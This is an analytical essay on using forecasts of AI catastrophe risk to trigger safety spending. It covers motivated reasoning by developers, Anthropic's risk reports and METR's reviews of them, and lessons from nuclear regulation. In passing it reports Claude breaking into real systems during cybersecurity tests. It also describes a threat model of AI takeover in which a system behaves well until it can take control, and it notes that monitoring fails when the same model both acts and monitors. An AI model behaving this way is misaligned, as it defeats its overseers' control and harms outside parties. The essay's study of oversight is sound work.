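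The method therefore depends on most of the error staying the same, which requires the same forecasters, question and way of combining answers every time. AIRO, the weekly series of forecasts by AI models, doesn't meet this requirement because its models change, and it is too new for anyone to know how much its errors persist. A developer who used it would need a forecast with a moving deadline, such as the risk within the next 12 months. That forecast started at 0.01 percent, so at two decimal places the smallest possible increase would double it.

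A rule based on annual changes also misses a gradual rise. A risk that doubled every year would grow from 1 to 8 percent in three years without tripling in any one year. The developer could catch this by comparing each estimate with that of a fixed starting year. Neither version responds to a risk that was high from the start, so a trigger based on changes makes most sense when the initial safety share is already adequate for the initial risk. Choosing that share requires a judgment about how high the risk is.

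### Testing forecasters on smaller harms

AI will probably cause many serious harms far short of catastrophe, and forecasts of those harms can be checked within a few years. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 30 possible harms a 10 percent chance and another gives each a 1 percent chance. If the harms are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 4 percent by the first forecaster's figures and 74 percent by the second's. If none happened, that would favor the second forecaster by a factor of 17, compared with a factor of less than 1.1 for ten years without a catastrophe.

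Suitable forecasts already exist. AIRO includes forecasts of cumulative harm from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave each of 18 categories of risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85 percent, so five years without any would be evidence against the experts' estimates. That evidence would be weaker if the categories share causes, as they probably do.

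The questions need precise definitions, including how large a part AI must play in a harm for it to count. When the funder Open Philanthropy examined old long-range forecasts, it found that many were too vague to assess. Whoever runs the test must also fix the list of questions in advance and score forecasts of harms that don't happen as well as those that do, to avoid rewarding forecasters who always expect the worst.

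Using these scores to choose or weight a panel assumes that whoever is best at forecasting smaller harms is also best at forecasting catastrophe. This is reasonable if a catastrophe would be a larger version of something familiar, such as a cyberattack that spreads further than its creators intended. It is much less reasonable for an AI takeover, which could depend on a system behaving well until it is able to take control, so a forecaster could correctly predict ten years of fraud and hacking and still have no idea how likely a takeover is.

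## Estimates made by people with a stake in the answer

The false-alarm and miss rates above assume that a panel is as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it. That may not be true if the people making the estimate have a stake in it. Under the running rule, a company of Anthropic's size whose estimate rises from 19 to 21 percent has to move about $1.6 billion of compute a quarter to safety research. That company also employs most of the people who know its models well enough to estimate the risk.

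Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach a welcome conclusion by examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. Suppose an AI system fails a safety test half the time. A manager who wants to launch it accepts every pass but has her team rerun each failure and record the second result. The recorded failure rate is 25 percent, even though every entry is true and she thinks she is being careful. Deliberate manipulation, such as reporting a number one doesn't believe or redefining a trigger to avoid it, is a separate problem. Fines may deter manipulation, but they do little to prevent motivated reasoning, because the person believes her own estimate.

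### The bargaining experiments

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had students negotiate in pairs over a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same file. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what the judge had awarded and earned a small bonus if the prediction was within $5,000.

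When the students knew their side before they read the file, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, differences in knowledge or character can't explain the gap. Most of the bias seems to have arisen while the students were reading.

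In a follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found that asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the bias, while telling them about it didn't. With the list, the gap fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and failures to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent.

These experiments are good evidence that a stake can bias a sincere prediction, even when people can earn a bonus for accuracy. They don't show how large the bias would be at an AI company. Its employees have far more money at stake than the students did, but they also spend months on their estimates and expect critics to read them.

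### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

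The launch range's safety officer had started from nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that a crewed vehicle must have a probability of success very close to 1, and so inferred that the risk was low from the need for it to be low.

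Feynman described a smaller test in his memoirs. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a shuttle engine would fail in flight. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third was 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or they might have believed the figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. The first would be manipulation, and the second could involve motivated reasoning. We can't tell from this case whether manipulation, motivated reasoning or plain ignorance produced the figure.

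The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39 percent by the engineers'. NASA later recalculated the risk with a model that included what it had learned from both accidents, and got roughly 1 in 10 per flight before the Challenger accident and about 1 in 90 at the end of the program. If 1 in 10 is right, the first 24 flights had only an 8 percent chance of all returning safely, so either the early crews were lucky or the model is too pessimistic. If the model is right, the engineers' estimate was also about ten times too low. A stake in the answer therefore can't account for the whole error, because hardly anyone at NASA had taken some of the dangers seriously.

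Even a much smaller bias than the managers' would affect a trigger. The earlier example had a limit of 2 percent and errors of a factor of ten. If the true risk is 10 percent, an unbiased panel misses the danger 23 percent of the time. If the panel's stake in the answer lowers its odds by a factor of three, it misses the danger 40 percent of the time. With a factor of 1,000, as at NASA, it does so 99 percent of the time. A regulator who knew the size of the bias could correct for it by lowering the limit.

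### How developers reach a verdict of "low"

Anthropic structured the argument in its August 2026 risk report as a calculation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is limited to certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the fraction of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

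Anthropic then estimates the factors in words. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent or 5 percent. Suppose a model with this flaw would cause a catastrophe half the time without safeguards, and the safeguards would fail to prevent 40 percent of those catastrophes. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.2 percent on the first reading and 1 percent on the second. A developer with a limit of 0.5 percent couldn't tell from the wording whether the risk exceeded it.

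According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and "low" in August. Mowshowitz reports that the August argument again led to "very low", but that Anthropic raised the rating one step because it had become less certain. It is sensible to allow for the chance that an argument is wrong, but the size of the step was a matter of judgment.

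The people who make these judgments mostly work for Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four authors and two internal reviewers. Anthropic published the August report under its own name. That report contains a review by Claude, which includes a disclosure of Claude's conflict of interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz.

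Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers in 2025, later estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10 percent. The pilot report had concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The two statements are compatible because the company's reports assess models it has already built, while Hubinger's figure includes models not yet built. For the same reason, a verdict of "low" is not enough to apply the running rule, which requires an estimate of the risk over the next three years.

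OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mainly published documents that record whether a model has reached a capability threshold, without rating the overall catastrophic risk. The nearest thing to a common assessment is from outside the companies, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might operate without permission. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about loss of control, and that most of those claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

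### What outside reviewers disputed

The evaluation group METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the arguments for them. In its review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

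The sharpest criticism concerned the February report's section on AI that automates research, where Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the verdict of "very low" because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

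The miscounted answer and the overlooked danger are weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Both made the risk look smaller, as we would expect from motivated reasoning, but two random errors would be in the same direction half the time.

A dispute in November shows more clearly how a stake in the answer could affect a trigger, because the disputed estimate was close to a limit. Anthropic's framework treats a doubling of the normal pace of progress as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August report. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's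 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public statement was not false, but readers could not learn from it how close the company was to the limit. The data were also inconclusive. METR's best guess for October was a pace about twice the historical one, but neither 1.3 nor 3 times the historical pace would have surprised its team. A range this wide leaves a lot of freedom to whoever chooses the number or the wording.

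METR's agreement with the verdicts is reassuring about the models it reviewed. But METR reasoned partly that a model had been in use for weeks and nothing terrible had happened. That argument can't be used to forecast future risk, and it is weaker for a model such as Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company uses internally and has no plans to release.

Mowshowitz also thinks the risk from current models is probably low but rejects several of Anthropic's arguments. The company lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could do great harm and explains why each is unlikely. He objects that we can learn little about a ninth danger from defenses against the eight already thought of. He also doubts that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop a pervasively misaligned model, because such a model would already have escaped detection. He writes that the company concedes a version of his objection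 at several points but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

### Reasons to guess low

AI companies have strong financial reasons to underestimate the risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A high official estimate of the danger from its models could put off investors and customers, and under a trigger the company would also lose compute. Employees who own shares, including those on the risk team, have the same interest.

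Some evidence suggests that the company has leaned this way in public. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, had caused incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, the company later retreated from that claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list of complaints and Amodei's reply, in which Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

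There is also evidence against simple concealment. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts that it could have kept to itself. The Next Web reports that the company had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring on balance, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them. However, even if Anthropic reported every fact, motivated reasoning could still lead it to interpret those facts too favorably.

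### Reasons to guess high

An alarming estimate attracts attention and implies the product is very powerful. It can also help an established company if it leads to rules that suit that company better than its rivals. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to do testing that Anthropic already does. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping regulation to serve the company being regulated).

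In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These costs are some evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger. They don't show that the leaders' probability estimates are right, and Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each measure. Some estimates are also hard to explain as hype. The 2023 survey's median of 5 percent came from academics as well as company employees, and a single answer among 1,321 would not help a respondent promote a product.

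Selection could raise estimates even if everyone is honest and reasons without bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 well-informed people put the risk at 20 percent and the other 900 put it at 1 percent. If the 100 are ten times as likely as the others to go into AI safety, they will make up 53 percent of that field. Even if nobody changes their mind, the median estimate will be 20 percent among the safety researchers, compared with 1 percent among all 1,000 people.

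This may explain part of the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But people who study a danger may also be right to worry about it, and we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation matters more. Selection can also lower estimates inside companies, because the most worried people may leave. Hubinger's post followed a colleague's resignation over similar fears, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

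A company gains from a low estimate of the risk from its own current models, but a high estimate for AI in general may bring it publicity and favorable rules. Anthropic's public record fits this pattern, but it also fits an honest belief that today's models are fairly safe and later ones may not be. If a trigger covered only a company's own systems, the company would mostly be under pressure to estimate low.

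Regulators have interests as well. The public will blame an official who permits a disaster but will hardly notice the benefits that a precaution delays, so officials have a reason to prefer high estimates. An official whose government wants to stay ahead of China also has a reason to prefer low ones. For AI, the case that regulators are biased rests on these incentives alone, because they have not published catastrophe estimates that anyone could check.

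Outside evaluators can have a stake in the answer too. METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments within six months, partly to conduct risk assessments, and demand for such work presumably grows with public concern. METR also has an opposing interest, because it depends on AI companies for access and acknowledges that they have given it free use of their models. Nobody has shown that either interest has changed its findings.

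### Putting evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

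This improved on earlier arrangements. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 published in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could then edit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

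The prospect of outside review seems to have already made Anthropic search its records more thoroughly. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found a fourth case, which the company had missed, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

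Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. The law requires banks to accept supervisors in their offices, whereas Anthropic admits its evaluators voluntarily. He also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, many will apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money may come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it approved. Aviation has long relied on certification staff employed by the manufacturers, so its record is a useful test of these fears.

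The objection is strongest for the probability estimates a trigger needs. An evaluator who puts the risk at 21 percent when her hosts put it at 19 is disagreeing with people she works alongside, and she has no evidence as solid as the transcript an evaluator can cite after finding a break-in.

Reviews also take time. METR published its findings on automated research 16 weeks after the July 15 cutoff of the report it reviewed. Under the running rule, the panel would have produced another estimate by then.

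### Separating the estimate from the bill

A more thorough remedy is to have the estimate made by people who would not pay for the shift. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. Similarly, AI developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which a regulator could use to hire the panel.

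Paying inspectors this way worked in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution inspector, and many inspectors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers assigned some inspectors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These inspectors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

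That scheme depends on a second inspector being able to measure the smoke from the same chimney, but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to check the panel's estimate. A central fund would remove the panel's financial reason to please a developer, but the regulator would still have to avoid choosing members in a way that biases the estimate.

The bargaining experiments suggest some easier precautions. Panel members could read the evidence and record a first estimate before learning the limit, or before learning which company the evidence concerns. Each could also write down the strongest reasons why the estimate might be wrong, since this helped the students when a warning about bias did not. A list of weaknesses is useful only if the author is willing to change the number. Anthropic's August report already has a section on limitations, but Mowshowitz complains that its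 concessions didn't affect the conclusions.

### Publishing the reasoning

If a panel publishes its evidence and each step of its argument, readers with different interests can check them. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists would have different incentives from company employees, because they would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less from faster progress. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

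Commercial secrecy limits how far this can go. METR freely stated its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and a safety advocate might share it, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material would have helped a rival.

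METR was at least free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A trigger could also treat secrecy as a reason for caution. For instance, the panel could publish two estimates, one based on everything it had seen and one based only on what it could show the public, and the higher would count. If a company hid reassuring evidence from the public, the higher public estimate would then apply. The rule would not stop a company from keeping alarming evidence from the panel, so the panel also needs the access that embedded evaluators have.

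## Numerical risk limits in nuclear power

A regulator of AI would face much the same problem as nuclear regulators, who need to know the probability of a disaster that has rarely happened and get most of their estimates from companies that would have to pay if the estimated risk were too high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published numerical limits for such estimates since the 1980s, but it doesn't base decisions on an estimate alone.

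### Event trees and fault trees

Reactor fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if its cooling fails. Engineers use two kinds of diagram to estimate how often fuel will melt. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree shows how the parts of one system could fail, and so how likely the whole system is to fail.

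Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every ten years. Two diesel generators should then start, but each fails 2 percent of the time. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the fuel, but the pump fails 5 percent of the time. The fault tree gives the chance that both generators fail as 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The event tree multiplies the probabilities along the branch that ends in core damage:

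0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.05 = 0.000002 per year, or once in 500,000 years.

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If a faulty repair procedure disables both at once 0.2 percent of the time (a common-cause failure), the chance of losing both rises from 0.04 to about 0.24 percent. Core damage then becomes six times as likely, at 1.2 in 100,000 per year. A full study adds up the frequencies of thousands of such accident sequences.

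### The 1975 study and its critics

Early attempts to calculate the risk went badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016) describes a 1957 government report for which some experts refused to give any probability, because giving a number would imply that the probability could be known. In 1965, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The lower figure would mean one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

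The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full risk assessment of nuclear plants. Sixty people led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT worked on it for three years. They had failure data for parts such as pumps and valves, but no meltdown had occurred in some 200 reactor-years (years of operation summed over all reactors). With 95 percent confidence, that record ruled out only a meltdown risk above about 1.5 percent per reactor per year. From the failure data, the team calculated a far lower risk of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. According to the study's summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

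After a congressman complained that the study looked more certain than it was, the NRC asked seven experts to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had too little data, handled common-cause failures poorly and used some faulty statistics. Other flaws made the risk look too high, such as ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

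Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report for the electricity industry, replied that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. Although it defended nuclear safety, the report acknowledged that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the 1975 study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small coolant leak and several operator errors. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research priorities didn't reflect this, and had recommended using the study's method to guide safety research. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk. This suggests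 that risk estimates may be more useful for choosing which safety research to do than for deciding how much to do.

### What the safety goals require

Two inquiries into Three Mile Island asked the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history published in 2025, describes the policy it adopted in response in 1986. The policy says that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to life and health, and it sets two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The *Reactor Safety Study* put an American's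 chance of dying in an accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, which would make the limit under the first objective about 1 in 1.6 million a year.

Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation. The NRC therefore mostly uses limits on two events that come before any deaths in an accident. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactivity escapes before people nearby can get away, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A plant exactly at the core-damage limit would meet the release limit if its containment building prevented such a release in more than nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

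These limits are proxies for risk, much as capability thresholds are for AI, but the NRC had plant risk studies to connect its limits with deaths. Its staff derived the release limit by working back from the objective for prompt deaths. The 1986 policy also suggested another proxy, a limit of one in a million on the chance of a "large release", but did not define the term. The staff spent years looking for a definition, concluded that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the objectives for deaths, and gave up in 1993.

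A plant that exceeds the numbers doesn't automatically have to close. In 1990, the commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. They use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, and each plant has to comply with the regulations.

The numbers matter more when the NRC wants to order an improvement beyond what it considers adequate protection. It must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, and it treats a reduction in core-damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 a year as clearly substantial. If a plant's total core-damage frequency is already lower than that, no improvement can reduce it by that much. The NRC may still argue for a smaller gain, but the limits can protect the plant's owner from new demands.

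The 1983 version of the NRC's policy also left sabotage out of its numerical limits because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The same difficulty applies to terrorists' use of AI, so a regulator might reasonably leave that danger out of the estimate of catastrophe risk and handle it with fixed safeguards.

### The closest precedent for a trigger

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, covers changes that a plant's owner wants to make to its licensed design or operation. The current version, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sorts proposals by how much they would raise the plant's core-damage frequency:

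| Increase per reactor-year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC will consider the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

The bands for large early releases are ten times lower. Suppose the owner of the plant in the earlier example wants to service the generators less often, which would raise each one's failure rate from 2 to 3 percent. The chance that both fail independently would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 percent. The core-damage frequency would therefore rise by 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.05, or 2.5 in a million, which puts the proposal in the middle band for core damage.

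A small increase in risk is only one of five conditions for a change to a plant. The change must also comply with existing rules unless the owner seeks an exemption, keep sufficient safety margins, and preserve the plant's layers of defense. The owner must also monitor its effects. The layers of defense are meant to prevent faults, stop a fault from damaging the core, contain any radioactivity, and protect people if it escapes. They exist partly because calculations cannot include failures nobody has foreseen.

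The NRC calls the boundaries between the bands "indicative" and reviews a proposal more closely as the estimate approaches a boundary. Such a decision is "risk-informed", meaning that officials weigh the estimate alongside other evidence. A "risk-based" decision, such as one made under the running rule for AI, follows from the estimate alone.

However, the NRC is stricter when owners approve their own changes. If a result is even slightly over the limit, they have to ask the NRC before going ahead. A similar division would make sense for AI. An independent regulator could use its judgment near the limit, while a developer that set off its own trigger would have to apply it strictly.

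Some errors also matter less when judging a change in risk. If the plant's risk model is wrong about earthquakes, the error affects the totals before and after the generator change equally, so it cancels out of the difference. But errors in the accident sequence that the change affects don't cancel. If the steam-driven pump really fails 50 percent of the time, the increase is 25 in a million, and the proposal belongs in the top band.

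The NRC uses mean estimates for its safety goals, so a small chance of a very high core-damage frequency counts for more than it would under the running rule, which uses the median.

The guide requires a better risk study when a decision relies on it more heavily. In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the NRC made plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the studies left out spent fuel stored at the plants. The guide now refers owners to a technical standard and to peer review, which answers part of the first objection. AI risk models have no comparable standard.

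### Core melts predicted and observed

Power reactors worldwide have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. In three major accidents, five reactor cores wholly or partly melted: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate depends on what we count:

| Count | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Rate |
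|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Major accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus three smaller melts | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The last row adds the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, where a small part of the fuel melted. People estimating the risk from today's plants may leave out these reactors because their designs are obsolete, and Chernobyl because its Soviet design differed greatly from Western reactors. Counts that include military and experimental reactors are higher.

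All of these rates are above the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000, but that doesn't prove the estimate wrong. If it was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 American reactor-years was still 22 percent. If it also applied worldwide, the chance of at least three accidents was about 8 percent. Leaving out Chernobyl, the chance of at least two was about a quarter. Counting Fukushima's three meltdowns separately brings the total to five, and the chance of five or more would be 0.4 percent if meltdowns were independent, but Fukushima's three had the same cause.

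The record is therefore some evidence that 1 in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors, but much weaker evidence that it was too low for American ones. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, later judged the study's frequencies "more or less right", according to Bartel. The industry's claim that the estimate was 12 times too high looks less plausible, because a rate of 1 in 240,000 would have given only a 2 percent chance of an American melt by now.

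Even 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt only weakly distinguish a melt rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year from a rate of 1 in 20,000, because that record is less than twice as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. AI developers don't have a comparable number of similar systems to observe.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and its backup generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant's defenses flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. The operators lost the ability to cool three reactors.

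A risk model that included only mechanical breakdowns would miss such an accident. Suppose the plant in the earlier example also faces a flood once in 1,000 years that cuts grid power, disables both generators and, half the time, disables the last pump too. The flood adds 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000, to the yearly core-damage frequency. That is about 40 times the earlier result and five times the NRC's limit, even though the original calculation was correct for the failures it covered.

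There had been warnings about such failures. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified a total loss of power as an important route to a meltdown, though the NRC didn't adopt a rule about it until 1988. Lewis and colleagues had also doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added little to the risk. AI developers could ask which single cause would defeat several safeguards at once. For example, if a company uses the same model to run its AI agents and to monitor them, one flaw in the model could affect both the agents and the monitoring.

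Fukushima also exposed a gap in the NRC's goals, which cover risks to health but set no limit on contaminated land. Radiation caused no deaths in the first weeks, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. After the accident, the NRC's staff offered the commissioners the option of a separate policy on property damage, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the agency's guidance on costs. A trigger defined by a million deaths would have a similar gap, since it would not cover an AI takeover that killed few people.

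### Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" rule

British law combines numerical limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. Operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which involves the "grossly disproportionate" test described earlier. The principle comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of a coal mine collapsed.

Suppose an extra pump costs £5 million and would prevent £1 million of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. But if the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than ten times the benefit, the operator has to install the pump.

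British regulators set a limit and a much lower objective for nuclear plants. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists a radiation limit of 100 millisieverts for people outside the site in accidents that start less than once in 10,000 years. The objective is 0.01 millisieverts. An operator that meets the limit still has to look for reasonable improvements.

The NRC considered a similar duty. Its 1982 draft goals would have required the risk to society to be as low as reasonably achievable, but the 1983 version dropped the phrase. That version also ruled out further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the numerical objectives.

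Under a British-style rule for AI, a developer would keep raising the share of its research devoted to safety until the cost of another percentage point was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. With no single trigger, the share would not jump suddenly from 6 to 30 percent, and a developer could not relax because the estimated probability of catastrophe was only 19 percent. But someone would have to estimate how much risk each extra point removes, which is much harder than estimating how much risk another pump removes at a nuclear plant.

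### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations and license reactors faster. One result is Part 53, an optional way to license new reactors, which took effect on April 29, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as risk-informed. In September, the NRC proposed using more risk-informed approaches at existing plants too, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

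In November, the NRC announced that its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would focus its reviews on novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee, a group of independent experts, drafted the first trial safety goals in 1980. The NRC argues that the change puts their expertise where it matters most, but fewer independent reviews could let more errors in risk studies go unnoticed.

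According to the NRC's history, the 1986 safety goals have not changed, and the 2018 version of Regulatory Guide 1.174 was still the latest in April 2026. A government can therefore change how much officials rely on risk estimates, and who checks them, without changing the published limits. An AI trigger would need rules about who reviews the estimate as well as a numerical threshold.

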